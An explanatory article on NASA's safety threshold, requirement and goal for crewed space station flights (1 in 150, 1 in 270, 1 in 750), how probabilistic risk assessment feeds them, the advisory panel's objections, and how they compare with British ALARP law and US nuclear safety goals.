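# NASA's safety thresholds and safety goals, and the duty to keep reducing risk

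## What a safety threshold, a safety goal and ALARP are

A safety threshold and a safety goal are two limits NASA sets on the probability that a crewed spacecraft will kill or permanently disable someone aboard. The threshold is the highest probability NASA will tolerate in a new system, and it is used in deciding whether to acquire that system. The goal is a lower probability that NASA expects the system to reach over the long term, as flights expose its weaknesses and engineers correct them. NASA adopted both around 2011 for crewed flights to the International Space Station. It also required each system to be "as safe as reasonably practicable", a duty closely related to the British legal principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Unlike a threshold or a goal, ALARP sets no fixed limit and instead requires weighing the remaining risk against the cost of reducing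 it further.

### Loss of crew, and what "1 in 270" means

Loss of crew is the death or permanent disability of one or more people aboard during a mission. An accident that kills one of four astronauts counts as one loss of crew, and so does an accident that kills all four.

NASA states its limits as a probability of loss of crew per mission. The best-known limit for flights to the space station, 1 in 270, allows a probability of about 0.37 per cent on each flight. A loss could happen on any flight, including the first. If every flight carried this risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least one loss of crew would be roughly 10 per cent over 30 flights and 63 per cent over 270.

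A new spacecraft has flown too few times for engineers to estimate such a probability from its flight record. A vehicle with a 1 in 270 risk of an accident per flight would probably complete thirty flights without one, but a much worse vehicle, with a risk of 1 in 100, would also do so about 74 per cent of the time. Engineers therefore calculate the probability using a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

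In a PRA, analysts list the accident scenarios that could end in loss of crew, estimate the probability of each, and add the probabilities. A scenario is usually a chain of events. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a booster explodes on 1 launch in 200 and that the capsule's escape system fails on 1 attempt in 10. The probability of both is 1 in 2,000. Add a parachute failure at 1 in 1,000 and a fatal puncture by orbital debris at 1 in 500, and the total is 0.35 per cent, or about 1 in 286. This vehicle just meets a limit of 1 in 270. If the analysts had overlooked one more scenario with a probability of 1 in 2,000, the true total would be 1 in 250 and the vehicle would not meet the limit.

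*The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes how analysts estimate each contributor to the risk. They use accident statistics where enough exist, build a model of the accident where they do not, and use an upper bound for contributors that are small anyway. Analysts also attach a range of uncertainty to each basic event and carry those ranges through the model, which gives a spread of possible values for the probability of loss of crew. For the space station flights, the NASA Administrator's 2011 letter on the limits specified the mean of that spread. When uncertainty is wide, the mean leans towards the bad end. If engineers think a valve is equally likely to fail once in 100 flights or once in 10,000, the mean is about 1 in 200.

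NASA did not intend the calculation alone to settle whether a spacecraft is safe. *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy* (Groen, 2011), a set of slides from NASA's safety office, reproduces the relevant requirement for human-rating, NASA's process for certifying that a vehicle is fit to carry people. It requires a spacecraft to meet probabilistic criteria derived from the thresholds and goals, with a specified degree of certainty. According to the rationale printed beneath the requirement, PRA rests on assumptions, calculated values are "not in themselves sufficient to determine that a system is safe", and meeting the numbers can be only one element of the case for a system.

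### Threshold, goal and the three regions between them

Groen's slides show the policy as a line of predicted risk, which the threshold and the goal divide into three regions. Risk above the threshold is intolerable for the mission. Risk between the threshold and the goal falls in what NASA called the safety improvement regime, where the agency may accept the vehicle but requires a continuous programme of safety upgrades. Risk below the goal is acceptable for the long term.

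NASA set both a safety threshold and a stricter safety goal because it expects a spacecraft's risk to fall over time. Dezfuli and colleagues write that the risk of a design on its first flights is typically unacceptable in the long term, and that human spaceflight programmes have been able to reduce it a good deal over their lives by learning from flight experience and analysis. If NASA had only the goal, it might never be able to fly a new vehicle, but if it had only the threshold, it could go on flying an immature vehicle at its initial risk indefinitely. According to Groen, most of the risk in a new design comes from what engineers have not yet learned about the vehicle, and random part failures account for less.

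NASA requires a system to be as safe as reasonably practicable, however safe it already is. This requirement is separate from the safety goal, so meeting the goal does not by itself mean that work on safety may stop, though someone looking only at the diagram could easily conclude that it does.

### ALARP in British law

The British duty goes back to a mining death. According to *Reasonably Practicable*, a Barbados Labour Department training presentation on safety case law, a section of underground roadway collapsed on a Mr Edwards as he walked along it, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran the mine. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether the Board had met its duties under the Coal Mines Act 1911.

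In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained what "reasonably practicable" requires. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and escapes the duty only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. This standard demands less than doing everything physically possible, but considerably more than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, which would reject a measure that costs slightly more than it is worth.

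The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, bases its enforcement on this reading. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and many regulations use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as equivalent to ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guidance for its own staff, presumes that employers will adopt a safety measure unless they can show that doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. As deliberately extreme examples, it says that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly proportionate.

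HSE offers no formula for cases between those extremes. Inspectors settle most of them by asking whether the employer follows recognised good practice, meaning standards that HSE has accepted as satisfying the law. Where the technology is new or the hazard large, they compare the risk with the sacrifice, sometimes by putting a price on both. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million for such calculations and regarded higher values as right for risks that people particularly dread. An employer may have to pay for a control that costs more than its priced benefit. How much more depends partly on the size of the risk, with larger risks justifying a larger disproportion. ALARP does not oblige an employer to install every conceivable control, or to bring old plant up to modern standards whatever the expense.

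The gross disproportion test has critics. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in a magazine for safety practitioners, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal prosecution, and came 25 years before the 1974 Act it now helps to interpret. SHP also reports that Lord Mance criticised the test in his lead judgment in the later case *Baker*. HSE still includes the test in its guidance, last updated in April 2023.

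### The Health and Safety Executive's three regions

HSE combines ALARP with a diagram much like NASA's, a triangle that is widest at the top, where risk is greatest. In the unacceptable region at the top, HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the tolerable region in the middle, people put up with a risk for the benefits of the activity, provided the risk is ALARP. The broadly acceptable region at the bottom contains risks that people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE defined these regions in the 1992 edition of its document on the risks of nuclear power stations, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (COMAH is the British regime for major accident hazards). It restated them for all workplace hazards in 2001.

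For risks of death, HSE attached annual figures to the boundaries:

| Boundary | Who is at risk | Annual risk of death to an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable / tolerable | Workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable / tolerable | Public, where others impose the risk on them | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable / broadly acceptable | Workers and public | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE also proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

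HSE described all of these as guidelines, warned against using them as rigid benchmarks, and conceded that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. In most British workplaces, then, the ALARP duty requires more risk reduction than the upper limit does.

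An astronaut who flies one mission at 1 in 270, in a vehicle whose likely accidents would kill everyone aboard, takes on nearly four times the risk that HSE would allow a worker over a whole year. HSE allowed for "fairly exceptional groups" above its limit, and astronauts would be an obvious candidate. The comparison is rough because HSE counts the risk to one person in a year, while NASA counts the risk that a mission ends in at least one death or permanent disability.

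The legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable applies even in the lowest region of HSE's diagram, below 1 in a million. HSE regards risks there as adequately controlled and would not usually ask for further reduction unless reasonably practicable measures are available, but employers must still reduce risk wherever that is reasonably practicable. The regulator simply expects to give these risks less attention. People often describe ALARP as a duty that applies only in the middle region, and the diagram can give that impression because HSE lists ALARP among the conditions for tolerating a risk there.

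### Earlier numerical goals for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quantified acceptable risk well before NASA did. Its final 1986 policy set two goals relative to the risks people already face. For an average person within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the prompt-death risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

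NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, shows that regulators changed their minds while drafting this policy about whether to keep reducing risk after meeting a goal. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a scheme close to the one NASA would adopt three decades later. Each rule on risk had an upper limit, above which the regulator would not accept the risk, and a lower safety goal. The committee added a duty to reduce risk further where the cost was reasonable, up to a tentative $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death. The NRC's 1982 draft kept that idea, with a cost-benefit test for improvements that would take risk below the numerical guidelines. The 1983 version reversed it, ending cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the design objectives.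 In 1986 the NRC dropped the cost-benefit criterion from the policy statement.

In 1990 the NRC told its staff that uncertainties in PRA were still too large for the numerical objectives in its safety goals to serve as licensing standards. The staff should instead use the objectives to judge whether the regulations as a whole were adequate. NASA used its threshold more directly, as a criterion for acquiring a particular spacecraft.

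### Why NASA wanted numbers

Part of the pressure came from how NASA made Space Shuttle launch decisions. In 2006 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's outside safety watchdog, said that discussion before a recent launch had focused on two of the 569 potentially catastrophic hazards then listed, and that nobody had assessed the overall likelihood of a catastrophe. The panel also found little agency guidance on which risks managers should accept. A limit on the total probability of losing the crew directly addresses the panel's complaint. When Groen later listed the policy's effects, the first was attention to total crew risk rather than to individual risks one at a time.

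The more immediate cause was a change in the human-rating rules. NASA had traditionally told developers how to make a spacecraft safe, chiefly through redundancy, meaning duplicate systems that keep the crew alive if one fails. The 2008 rules replaced many of these instructions with risk-informed design, in which developers analyse the whole vehicle to decide how much backup each function needs. This lets a designer leave out a spare component that adds weight but little safety, and use the saved weight to address a more dangerous weakness. It also means that developers can no longer tell when a design is finished just by counting backups.

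In 2009 the panel applauded the change (recommendation 2009-01-02a) because identifying risks early could produce designs that were more efficient, safer, or both. But it objected that the approach was "viable only if a common understanding of 'sufficiently safe' exists". The rules left that judgement to each programme, so different developers could end up with different standards. The panel thought the problem would be worst for vehicles that NASA did not build, such as those of commercial firms or other countries' space programmes, on which NASA might later want to fly its own astronauts.

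The panel recommended that NASA state acceptable risk levels directly, with confidence intervals, for each category of activity, and share them with outside organisations that might build crewed vehicles. It added that NASA could build on the thresholds that Constellation, the agency's programme at the time for returning astronauts to the Moon, had already set for several types of mission.

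## How NASA chose its numbers for flights to the space station

In 2009, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel asked NASA for acceptable risk levels. The matter had become urgent because NASA now planned to buy flights from private companies. The panel warned that nobody could evaluate the safety of commercial designs until NASA set an acceptable probability of losing the crew, in a passage reproduced by the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. NASA answered the request in March 2010, and the panel closed the matter that April, according to the panel's *Recommendations*, a log of its requests and NASA's responses.

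Constellation had already required a loss-of-crew probability of no more than 1 in 1,000 for a flight to the station. The new scheme that NASA officials presented to the panel in July 2010 set the figure for designers at 1 in 270, which permits nearly four times as much risk.

### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 270

The older figure came from NASA's Astronaut Office, which set out its safety position on the Shuttle's successor in May 2004, fifteen months after the loss of *Columbia*. The office wanted a tenfold cut in the risk of killing the crew during ascent, which it thought existing technology could deliver. It expressed this goal as a probability of at least 0.999 that the crew would survive the climb to orbit. The rocket itself can be less reliable than that if the crew can escape when it fails.

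The focus on launch made sense at the time because both fatal Shuttle accidents began during ascent. Dezfuli and colleagues recount that a leaking joint in *Challenger*'s booster led to the rupture of the fuel tank, and that foam from *Columbia*'s tank punctured a wing, letting in hot plasma during re-entry. The Shuttle carried its crew alongside the tank and had no system for escaping a failing rocket. A capsule on top of the rocket, with an escape system, would avoid much of this danger.

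In 2005 NASA's Exploration Systems Architecture Study, which selected the capsule and rockets for Constellation, set the same goal in different terms: the new system would be ten times safer than the Shuttle. That matches the figure of 1 in 1,000 only if the Shuttle's own risk was about 1 in 100. Groen cites a 2010 study that traced how the Shuttle's risk changed over the years as NASA altered the design. By the end of the programme it was 1 in 90, according to Space.com's *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*.

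Constellation then adopted 1 in 1,000 for its entire missions to the station, although the Astronaut Office had been writing only about the ascent, which lasts minutes. Constellation's capsule would also stay docked for about six months and bring the crew home. NASA eventually recognised that the figure had not accounted for the long stay in orbit.

While the crew lives on the station, their capsule stays docked to take them home. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document*, the rulebook for commercial crew vehicles, requires a capsule to be able to stay docked for 210 days, which covers a normal stay of 180 days plus 30 in reserve. Throughout that time, micrometeoroids and orbital debris can hit it. Ed Mango, who headed NASA's Commercial Crew Program, explained in an *Air & Space Magazine* interview excerpted by Boing Boing (2011) that a damaged heat shield may do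 no harm while the capsule is docked but destroy it on the way home. NASA therefore treats damage that the crew might not detect before leaving orbit as a loss of crew. Mango said debris drove the mission figure to 1 in 270.

NASA's rulebook limits the combined risk of ascent and entry to 1 in 500, or 0.2 per cent. The figure for the whole mission is 1 in 270, or 0.37 per cent. A vehicle that uses its whole allowance for launch and return can therefore add about 0.17 per cent, or 1 in 590, for its time in orbit, which is nearly half the total. The old limit for the whole mission was 0.1 per cent.

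The move to 1 in 270 partly corrected a mistake, since nobody had arrived at 1 in 1,000 by considering a 210-day mission. NASA could instead have kept 1 in 1,000 for the whole mission and told designers to achieve the extra safety through better shielding, more inspection or shorter stays. The panel would soon press NASA on whether such a vehicle was possible.

### Whether launch and return are limited to 1 in 500 or 1 in 1,000

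Some accounts put the limits for ascent and entry at 1 in 500 each, and others at 1 in 1,000 each. When Mango was asked whether the probability had to be better than 1 in 1,000, he replied that NASA had separated the phases and required 1 in 500 for ascent, and that "independently for entry it's 1 in 500".

Revision F of the rulebook, from September 2017, requires the mean probability of loss of crew to be no greater than 1 in 500 for ascent and entry *combined*. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* likewise describes a 1-in-500 chance of a fatality "during launch and reentry", and the figure NASA gave the panel in 2010 also covered both phases. If a vehicle's risk divides evenly between the two phases, each can be no worse than 1 in 1,000. That would explain why some accounts give the stricter figure, which is also what the Astronaut Office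 wanted for ascent.

Two separate limits of 1 in 500 would also fit badly with the whole-mission limit of 1 in 270. A vehicle that only just met both would have a risk of 1 in 250 before counting any risk from debris, which is already too high. The combined reading is the right one, at least for the rule as it stood in 2017. Mango may have misspoken or been describing an earlier version.

He wanted separate limits so that a company could not argue that an excellent ascent system excused weaker protection on the way down. A combined limit allows that trade. A vehicle with an ascent risk of 1 in 5,000 can have an entry risk of about 1 in 556 and still comply. NASA restrains the trade with a design rule that applies however low the ascent risk is. The systems that guide and steer the capsule through the deorbit burn, entry and landing must either keep the crew safe after two failures, or keep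 them safe after one and have a backup of a different kind from the system it replaces.

### Three levels in place of one

In July 2010, NASA described three levels of acceptable risk. It called the safety threshold the "Agency acquisition threshold", the safety requirement the "build to" level, and the safety goal the "long-term maturity goal". The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2010* (2011) lists their values for a 210-day station mission. The last column of the table shows what each level would mean over twenty flights if every flight carried that risk. Twenty flights would take ten years at NASA's minimum rate of two crewed launches a year.

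| Level | Probability of loss of crew | Use | Chance of at least one loss in 20 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety threshold | 1 in 150 (0.67%) | A breach would normally end the programme | 12.5% |
| Safety requirement | 1 in 270 (0.37%) | Designers build to it | 7.2% |
| Safety goal | 1 in 750 (0.13%) | Upgrades continue towards it over the long term | 2.6% |

Suppose analysts calculate a risk of 1 in 200 for a new capsule. The capsule misses the requirement, so the builder must improve it or NASA must decide what to do about the shortfall, but the risk is still below the level at which NASA would normally cancel. A risk of 1 in 140 is above that level. At 1 in 300, the capsule meets the requirement but still carries two and a half times the risk NASA wants in the long run.

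News reports often blur these distinctions. Space.com, for instance, called 1 in 270 a "safety threshold" in a headline, but it is the requirement. A contractor that misses the requirement may still be well within the threshold.

According to the panel's report, NASA made the requirement stricter than the threshold to leave a buffer. The buffer is about 0.3 percentage points, or 1 in 340, which is 44 per cent of the risk the threshold allows. It gives NASA some protection if the true risk is higher than calculated, though the panel doubted that it was enough.

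A single limit can leave unclear which stage of a vehicle's life it covers, and having several levels also helps with this. Groen distinguishes three ways of estimating risk. An estimate can apply to a first flight, before anything has been demonstrated in the air, to an operational vehicle whose ability to do the mission NASA has confirmed, or to the design's ultimate capability, when only uncontrollable risks remain. Past programmes assumed the last of these, a "mature system", so their estimates gave little information about the danger to the first crew. The 2010 scheme at least has separate limits for the early and mature stages.

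The panel, which had spent years asking how safe was safe enough, praised this part of NASA's work. It agreed that a probability should not be used as a simple cutoff between "safe" and "unsafe", because knowledge of a system should grow with use.

### The 2011 decision memorandum

NASA made its limits official in 2011 with a decision memorandum for the Administrator, Charles Bolden, titled *Agency's Safety Goals and Thresholds for Crew Transportation Missions to the International Space Station*. The memorandum set no limits for other missions, such as flights to the Moon.

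The memorandum specified both the mean as the measure and how analysts should calculate it. According to Dezfuli and colleagues, they had to use methods that NASA accepted, similar to those of the Shuttle, space station and Constellation programmes. The method matters almost as much as the number, because two teams can reach different answers for the same capsule if one includes a class of accident that the other leaves out. A company under pressure to meet 1 in 270 would have a reason to prefer the method that gave the lower estimate of risk. The agency's limits did not address how to allow for accidents that no analysis had foreseen.

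The exact values in the memorandum have not been confirmed from a primary source. Dezfuli and colleagues explain its method but don't quote its numbers, so the best available figures are the panel's threshold of 1 in 150 and goal of 1 in 750. The panel's report, sent to Congress on 13 January 2011, described a review that NASA had carried out during 2010. Bolden could have approved different values, but this seems unlikely because the build-to level of 1 in 270 carried over unchanged into the commercial contracts.

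Later rules fit the panel's figures but do not prove them. The 2017 edition of the rulebook, which NASA describes as consistent with its goals and thresholds for crewed vehicles, sets a whole-mission limit of 1 in 200. That is stricter than a threshold of 1 in 150. It is looser than 1 in 270, but NASA calculates it differently, giving the vehicle no credit for safety measures that the station carries out, such as inspections of the heat shield. NASA says this is because the provider alone should be responsible for meeting the limit, and a company cannot control what the station's crew does.

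### The panel's objection and NASA's reply

In its annual report, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel liked the structure but wrote that the numbers "may not be as safe as modern technology can and should provide". The new limits improved on the Shuttle by less than the panel had expected. The Shuttle was a complicated vehicle built for many kinds of mission, with a 30-year-old design and no abort system, so a simpler modern capsule ought to be much safer. The requirement of 1 in 270 is three times better than the Shuttle's final figure of 1 in 90. The long-term goal of 1 in 750 is about eight times better, still short of the tenfold gain that NASA had advertised in 2005.

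This comparison is a little unfair to NASA, because Shuttle flights lasted a couple of weeks and the new limits cover 210 days. If the risk in orbit grows in proportion to time, a capsule that just met the limits would have a risk of about 1 in 470 on a two-week flight, making it roughly five times safer than the Shuttle. That is a larger gain, but still only half of what NASA had promised.

The panel also wanted stricter numbers because calculated risk leaves out unknown hazards, which it said had historically made up most of the danger in human spaceflight. A design therefore needs a substantial margin to allow for them. And the new vehicles might fly for another thirty years, which made small safety improvements over the Shuttle seem too modest.

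The panel's underlying objection was to how NASA had arrived at 1 in 270. NASA had started with a limit, found that a long mission in the planned kind of vehicle could not meet it, and raised the limit. The panel thought NASA had let the weaknesses of a design determine how much risk to tolerate, when it should have used the limit to push for a safer design.

In recommendation 2010-03-01a, the panel asked NASA to re-evaluate its loss-of-crew criteria and determine whether they were the best that future "safety-optimized" spacecraft could reasonably provide. It wanted the people affected and the technical community to take part, and accepted that they should consider technical feasibility and effects on the mission. It also wanted the next set of numbers to encourage continuous improvement and to come with a written rationale that people could understand by comparison with other risks NASA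 had accepted.

NASA replied on 3 May 2011, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel responded on 14 December, and the recommendation is now closed. The panel's log lists those dates but none of the arguments, so it doesn't show why NASA kept its numbers. The closure is not good evidence that the panel was persuaded, because the panel's responses to about forty other recommendations have the same date, which suggests it was clearing a backlog. The number did not change. Mango was still quoting 1 in 270 that December, and the later contracts with Boeing and SpaceX contained the same figure, which both companies had trouble meeting.

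In a related recommendation, 2010-04-02a, the panel asked NASA to publish all three levels for commercial providers and to write the goal itself into the contract documents. NASA was planning fixed-price contracts, under which a company keeps whatever it does not spend. In its annual report, the panel warned that such contractors tend to cut costs and that employees can come under pressure to provide less safety. A company paid a fixed price to meet 1 in 270 has little commercial reason to aim for 1 in 750. The panel closed this recommendation too, after a second response in June 2012, but the contracts required the middle level, not the goal.

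### Whether feasibility is a proper basis for a limit

The original figure of 1 in 1,000 was also based on feasibility. The Astronaut Office chose a tenfold improvement partly because it believed that engineers could achieve one. The panel, too, wanted the best level of safety that future spacecraft could "reasonably" provide. Neither proposed to set a limit solely by deciding how much danger an astronaut should face. NASA and the panel disagreed over whether to judge feasibility by the kind of spacecraft NASA already had in view or by one designed for safety from the beginning.

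There is a good practical case for NASA's approach. If no vehicle can meet a limit, the agency must either stop flying or waive the limit every time, and after a few waivers contractors would reasonably conclude that it was negotiable. Debris also differs from an ordinary design flaw because any capsule docked to the station for 210 days will be exposed to it. Holding a long mission to a number chosen for an ascent would have been arbitrary.

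But the same reasoning can excuse almost any newly found risk. Suppose a capsule just meets a limit of 1 in 270, and analysts then discover a faulty valve that adds a risk of 1 in 500. If NASA raises the limit to about 1 in 175 to cover the new risk, the capsule still complies even though it is now known to be more dangerous, and the builder has no reason to fix the valve. NASA cannot use a limit that moves in this way to decide whether to acquire a system.

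NASA cannot remove debris from orbit, but it can reduce the risk to a capsule by adding shielding, inspecting the heat shield before the crew leaves, and shortening the time docked. If the orbital risk is proportional to time, cutting the stay from 210 days to 150, the shortest crew rotation NASA's rulebook provides for, would reduce a capsule's overall risk from 1 in 270 to about 1 in 310. NASA evidently came to see the risk as partly controllable, because its rulebook mentions inspections by the station as a further safeguard beyond the vehicle's own 1 in 200. These measures add weight, take up crew time or require extra launches. Weighing those drawbacks against the reduction in risk is different from concluding that the limit must accommodate the risk because the present design carries it.

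Much of the difficulty goes away if the three levels are set on different bases. Feasibility is a sensible basis for the safety requirement, because nobody can build to an unachievable number, and for the safety goal, which is a judgement about what a mature system could achieve. It is a poor basis for the threshold, because the separate duty to make a system as safe as reasonably practicable already covers feasibility. Dezfuli and colleagues define that duty by comparison with the available alternatives, so a threshold set at what current designs can achieve adds little to it. A threshold adds something if it is based on a judgement about how much risk is too much even when nothing safer is available, as HSE's upper limits are.

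On this view 1 in 270 is defensible as a requirement, especially as NASA kept the equivalent of 1 in 1,000 each for launch and return. The threshold of 1 in 150 most needs a justification, because it is the only one of the three numbers whose breach would normally end a programme. It is a meaningful limit, since a capsule would fail it by having 1.8 times the risk that the requirement allows. The panel asked for a "formalized and documented rationale" for all three levels, but its report contains no argument for choosing 1 in 150 over 1 in 100 or 1 in 200.

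## What is required between the threshold and the goal

A capsule with a risk of 1 in 300 passes NASA's threshold of 1 in 150 for space station flights but falls well short of the goal of 1 in 750. NASA may acquire it and fly astronauts in it, provided the agency runs the proactive programme of safety upgrades and improvements that the human-rating rules require. This work must continue until the vehicle meets the goal or the spaceflight programme ends. Dezfuli and colleagues point out in their 2014 paper that the 2008 edition of the rules sets no rate of improvement, so NASA has no deadline for meeting the goal.

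A programme must keep working to reduce risk, but it does not have to reach the goal. For example, a programme that upgrades its vehicle every year, brings the risk from 1 in 300 to 1 in 400, and closes before reaching the goal has complied with the rules. A programme that leaves its vehicle unchanged at 1 in 300 has broken them, even if no accident happens. On a natural reading of "proactive", a programme that only repairs faults after they cause trouble has also broken them.

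These rules bind NASA's own programmes. A later edition, NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), states that compliance is mandatory. Its printed expiry date was July 2022, but NASA staff still rely on the rules. *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2025) cites them as requiring Administrator-approved goals and thresholds for crewed missions.

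### Why the minimum tightens

NASA's "minimum tolerable level of safety" for a vehicle rises over the vehicle's life. Volume 2 of NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014) defines the goal as the highest tolerable probability of loss once a system has operated long enough for engineers to uncover and correct its significant hidden risks. The goal is therefore a limit, like the threshold, but it takes effect later. A risk of 1 in 300 is tolerable on an early flight and, in principle, intolerable on a late one, even if the vehicle has not changed.

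NASA accepts the higher initial risk because flights expose faults that engineers can then correct. Once flights have exposed those faults, NASA no longer has that reason for accepting the risk.

Risk also accumulates over repeated flights. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought the new vehicles might fly for thirty years, or sixty flights at two a year. At a risk of 1 in 150 per flight, the chance of at least one loss of crew over sixty flights would be about 33 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent at 1 in 750. A risk that NASA would accept for a few early flights can be much too high for a routine service.

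The duty to keep reducing risk assumes that NASA can change the vehicle after it has flown. Engineers can modify a reusable spacecraft between flights, and they can improve the next unit of one that comes off a production line. Software updates from mission control may be the only possible change to a one-off spacecraft that never returns, so a long-term goal is of little use for it.

The minimum can also become stricter from one vehicle to the next. NASA writes in the handbook that few technologies have an inherent limit on their safety, and that people expect more as they learn what is possible. For example, according to the 2025 guidance by Dezfuli and colleagues, the threshold for station flights began as a requirement that a new vehicle be at least as safe, for ascent and entry combined, as the Shuttle was at the end of its operational life. NASA then used the Shuttle's risk assessment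 to set the number at no worse than 1 in 300 missions.

The Shuttle's final level of risk thus became the starting point for its successors, which would have had an easier threshold to meet if NASA had stopped improving the Shuttle earlier. The comparison also provides part of the rationale the panel had asked for, but it covers only launch and return, so it does not explain why NASA chose 1 in 150 for a whole 210-day mission.

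### The two principles of adequate safety

To be "adequately safe" by NASA's definition, a system must meet the minimum level of safety and also be as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP). NASA (2011) paired these conditions in Volume 1 of the handbook, and Volume 2 keeps them. A system is ASARP if any further gain in safety would make cost, schedule or technical performance intolerably or disproportionately worse. Both conditions apply throughout the system's design, construction and operation.

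NASA checks whether a system meets the minimum by comparing its risk with a threshold, and whether it is ASARP by comparing it with the alternatives NASA could have chosen. Suppose a company offers two capsules, with risks of 1 in 300 and 1 in 500, that cost the same, would be ready at the same time and can carry the same crew and cargo. Both meet the threshold of 1 in 150, but NASA would violate the ASARP principle if it chose the riskier one.

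Dezfuli and colleagues give an ethical reason for ASARP, calling it "ethically problematic" to accept a given level of safety when engineers could easily improve on it. They also want decision makers to give safety more weight than cost, schedule or technical performance when choosing between designs. Several designs may satisfy ASARP, and engineers and managers have to judge where the boundary lies, using methods such as comparing the safety and cost of each alternative.

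### Four possible states of a system

A system can satisfy either principle without the other, so NASA distinguishes four states:

| | As safe as reasonably practicable | Not as safe as reasonably practicable |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the minimum** | Adequately safe | Sub-optimally safe as designed |
| **Does not meet the minimum** | Inherently unsafe type of system | Unsafe as designed |

The handbook gives no examples, so the ones below are invented. They take the threshold of 1 in 150 as the minimum.

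A new capsule with a risk of 1 in 300 can be adequately safe. Suppose its engineers have examined every improvement they can identify, and the best would ground the capsule for two years to bring the risk down to 1 in 305. NASA can reasonably decline it, but must continue the upgrade programme because the capsule has not reached the goal of 1 in 750 and the next few flights may reveal an improvement worth making.

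A capsule can meet both the threshold and the goal and still be only sub-optimally safe. Suppose a mature capsule has a risk of 1 in 800, which is already better than the goal. Before departure, the station's crew could photograph its heat shield with a camera they already have, which would take an hour and cut the risk to 1 in 1,000. If NASA skips the inspection, then in the handbook's terms it still has an opportunity to improve safety within its existing constraints and should pursue it.

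A type of system is inherently unsafe if its builders have done everything practicable and it still cannot meet the safety threshold. For example, a capsule docked for 210 days might have a risk of 1 in 100, mostly from debris, and the shielding needed to meet the threshold might make it too heavy for any available rocket. NASA would then need a different kind of vehicle or a shorter mission. It could not use the ASARP principle to excuse missing the threshold.

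NASA found that the kind of capsule it planned could not meet Constellation's risk limit of 1 in 1,000 on a 210-day mission, so it raised the limit. The panel objected to this change. The handbook gives NASA some support, since it advises officials to set feasible minimum levels of safety. But if officials lower the minimum whenever a design fails to meet it, they will never find any type of system inherently unsafe.

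Suppose a capsule has a risk of 1 in 120 because its builder left out a cheap backup for the parachute release. If adding the backup removes a risk of 1 in 400, the capsule improves to 1 in 171 and meets the minimum. If it removes a risk of only 1 in 1,000, the capsule improves to 1 in 136 and still falls short. In that case, if no other practicable improvement remains, the capsule is an inherently unsafe type.

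### The duty continues beyond the goal

NASA's upgrade programme applies between the threshold and the goal, while the duty to make a system as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP) applies at every level of risk. People often merge the two and describe the scheme as a duty to reduce risk as far as practicable between the threshold and the goal, which is an easy conclusion to draw from Groen's diagram of the two lines.

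| | Risk above the threshold | Risk between the threshold and the goal | Risk below the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acquisition** | NASA would not normally acquire the system | NASA may acquire it | NASA may acquire it |
| **Upgrade programme** | Does not arise unless NASA accepts the system | Required | No longer required |
| **ASARP** | Applies | Applies | Applies |

Several passages in NASA's documents contradict the common description. NASA states in the handbook that ASARP does not refer to a system's absolute level of safety. Dezfuli and colleagues list, as one means of achieving ASARP, continuing safety analysis, with mitigation where appropriate, for the life of the programme "regardless of the satisfaction of the safety goal". Under their 2025 guidance, staying within any limit on risk is necessary, but it is not enough if NASA or its contractor could practicably have adopted a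 safer solution and did not.

NASA also applies ASARP where there is no threshold or goal, so the duty is not limited to the range between them. The handbook suggests that ASARP may be enough by itself for less severe losses, such as the loss of a replaceable piece of equipment. The 2025 guidance likewise recommends it as the only standard for low-priority objectives.

The two duties differ in force. The upgrade programme comes from compulsory rules, while the handbook, which contains the fuller account of ASARP, is guidance. The acquirer, the NASA organisation that commissions a system, may accept or reject the risk whether or not anyone has followed that guidance. The 2025 document is also guidance, offered as a possible template for future rules. An official who stopped all improvement once the goal was met would depart from NASA's stated principles but would not break the upgrade requirement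 as Dezfuli and colleagues describe it.

### How ASARP compares with ALARP

Like the British ALARP duty, ASARP requires people to weigh a gain in safety against its cost, and it applies at every level of risk. But HSE expects to give less attention to risks in its "broadly acceptable" region, below 1 in a million a year, and NASA has no equivalent region.

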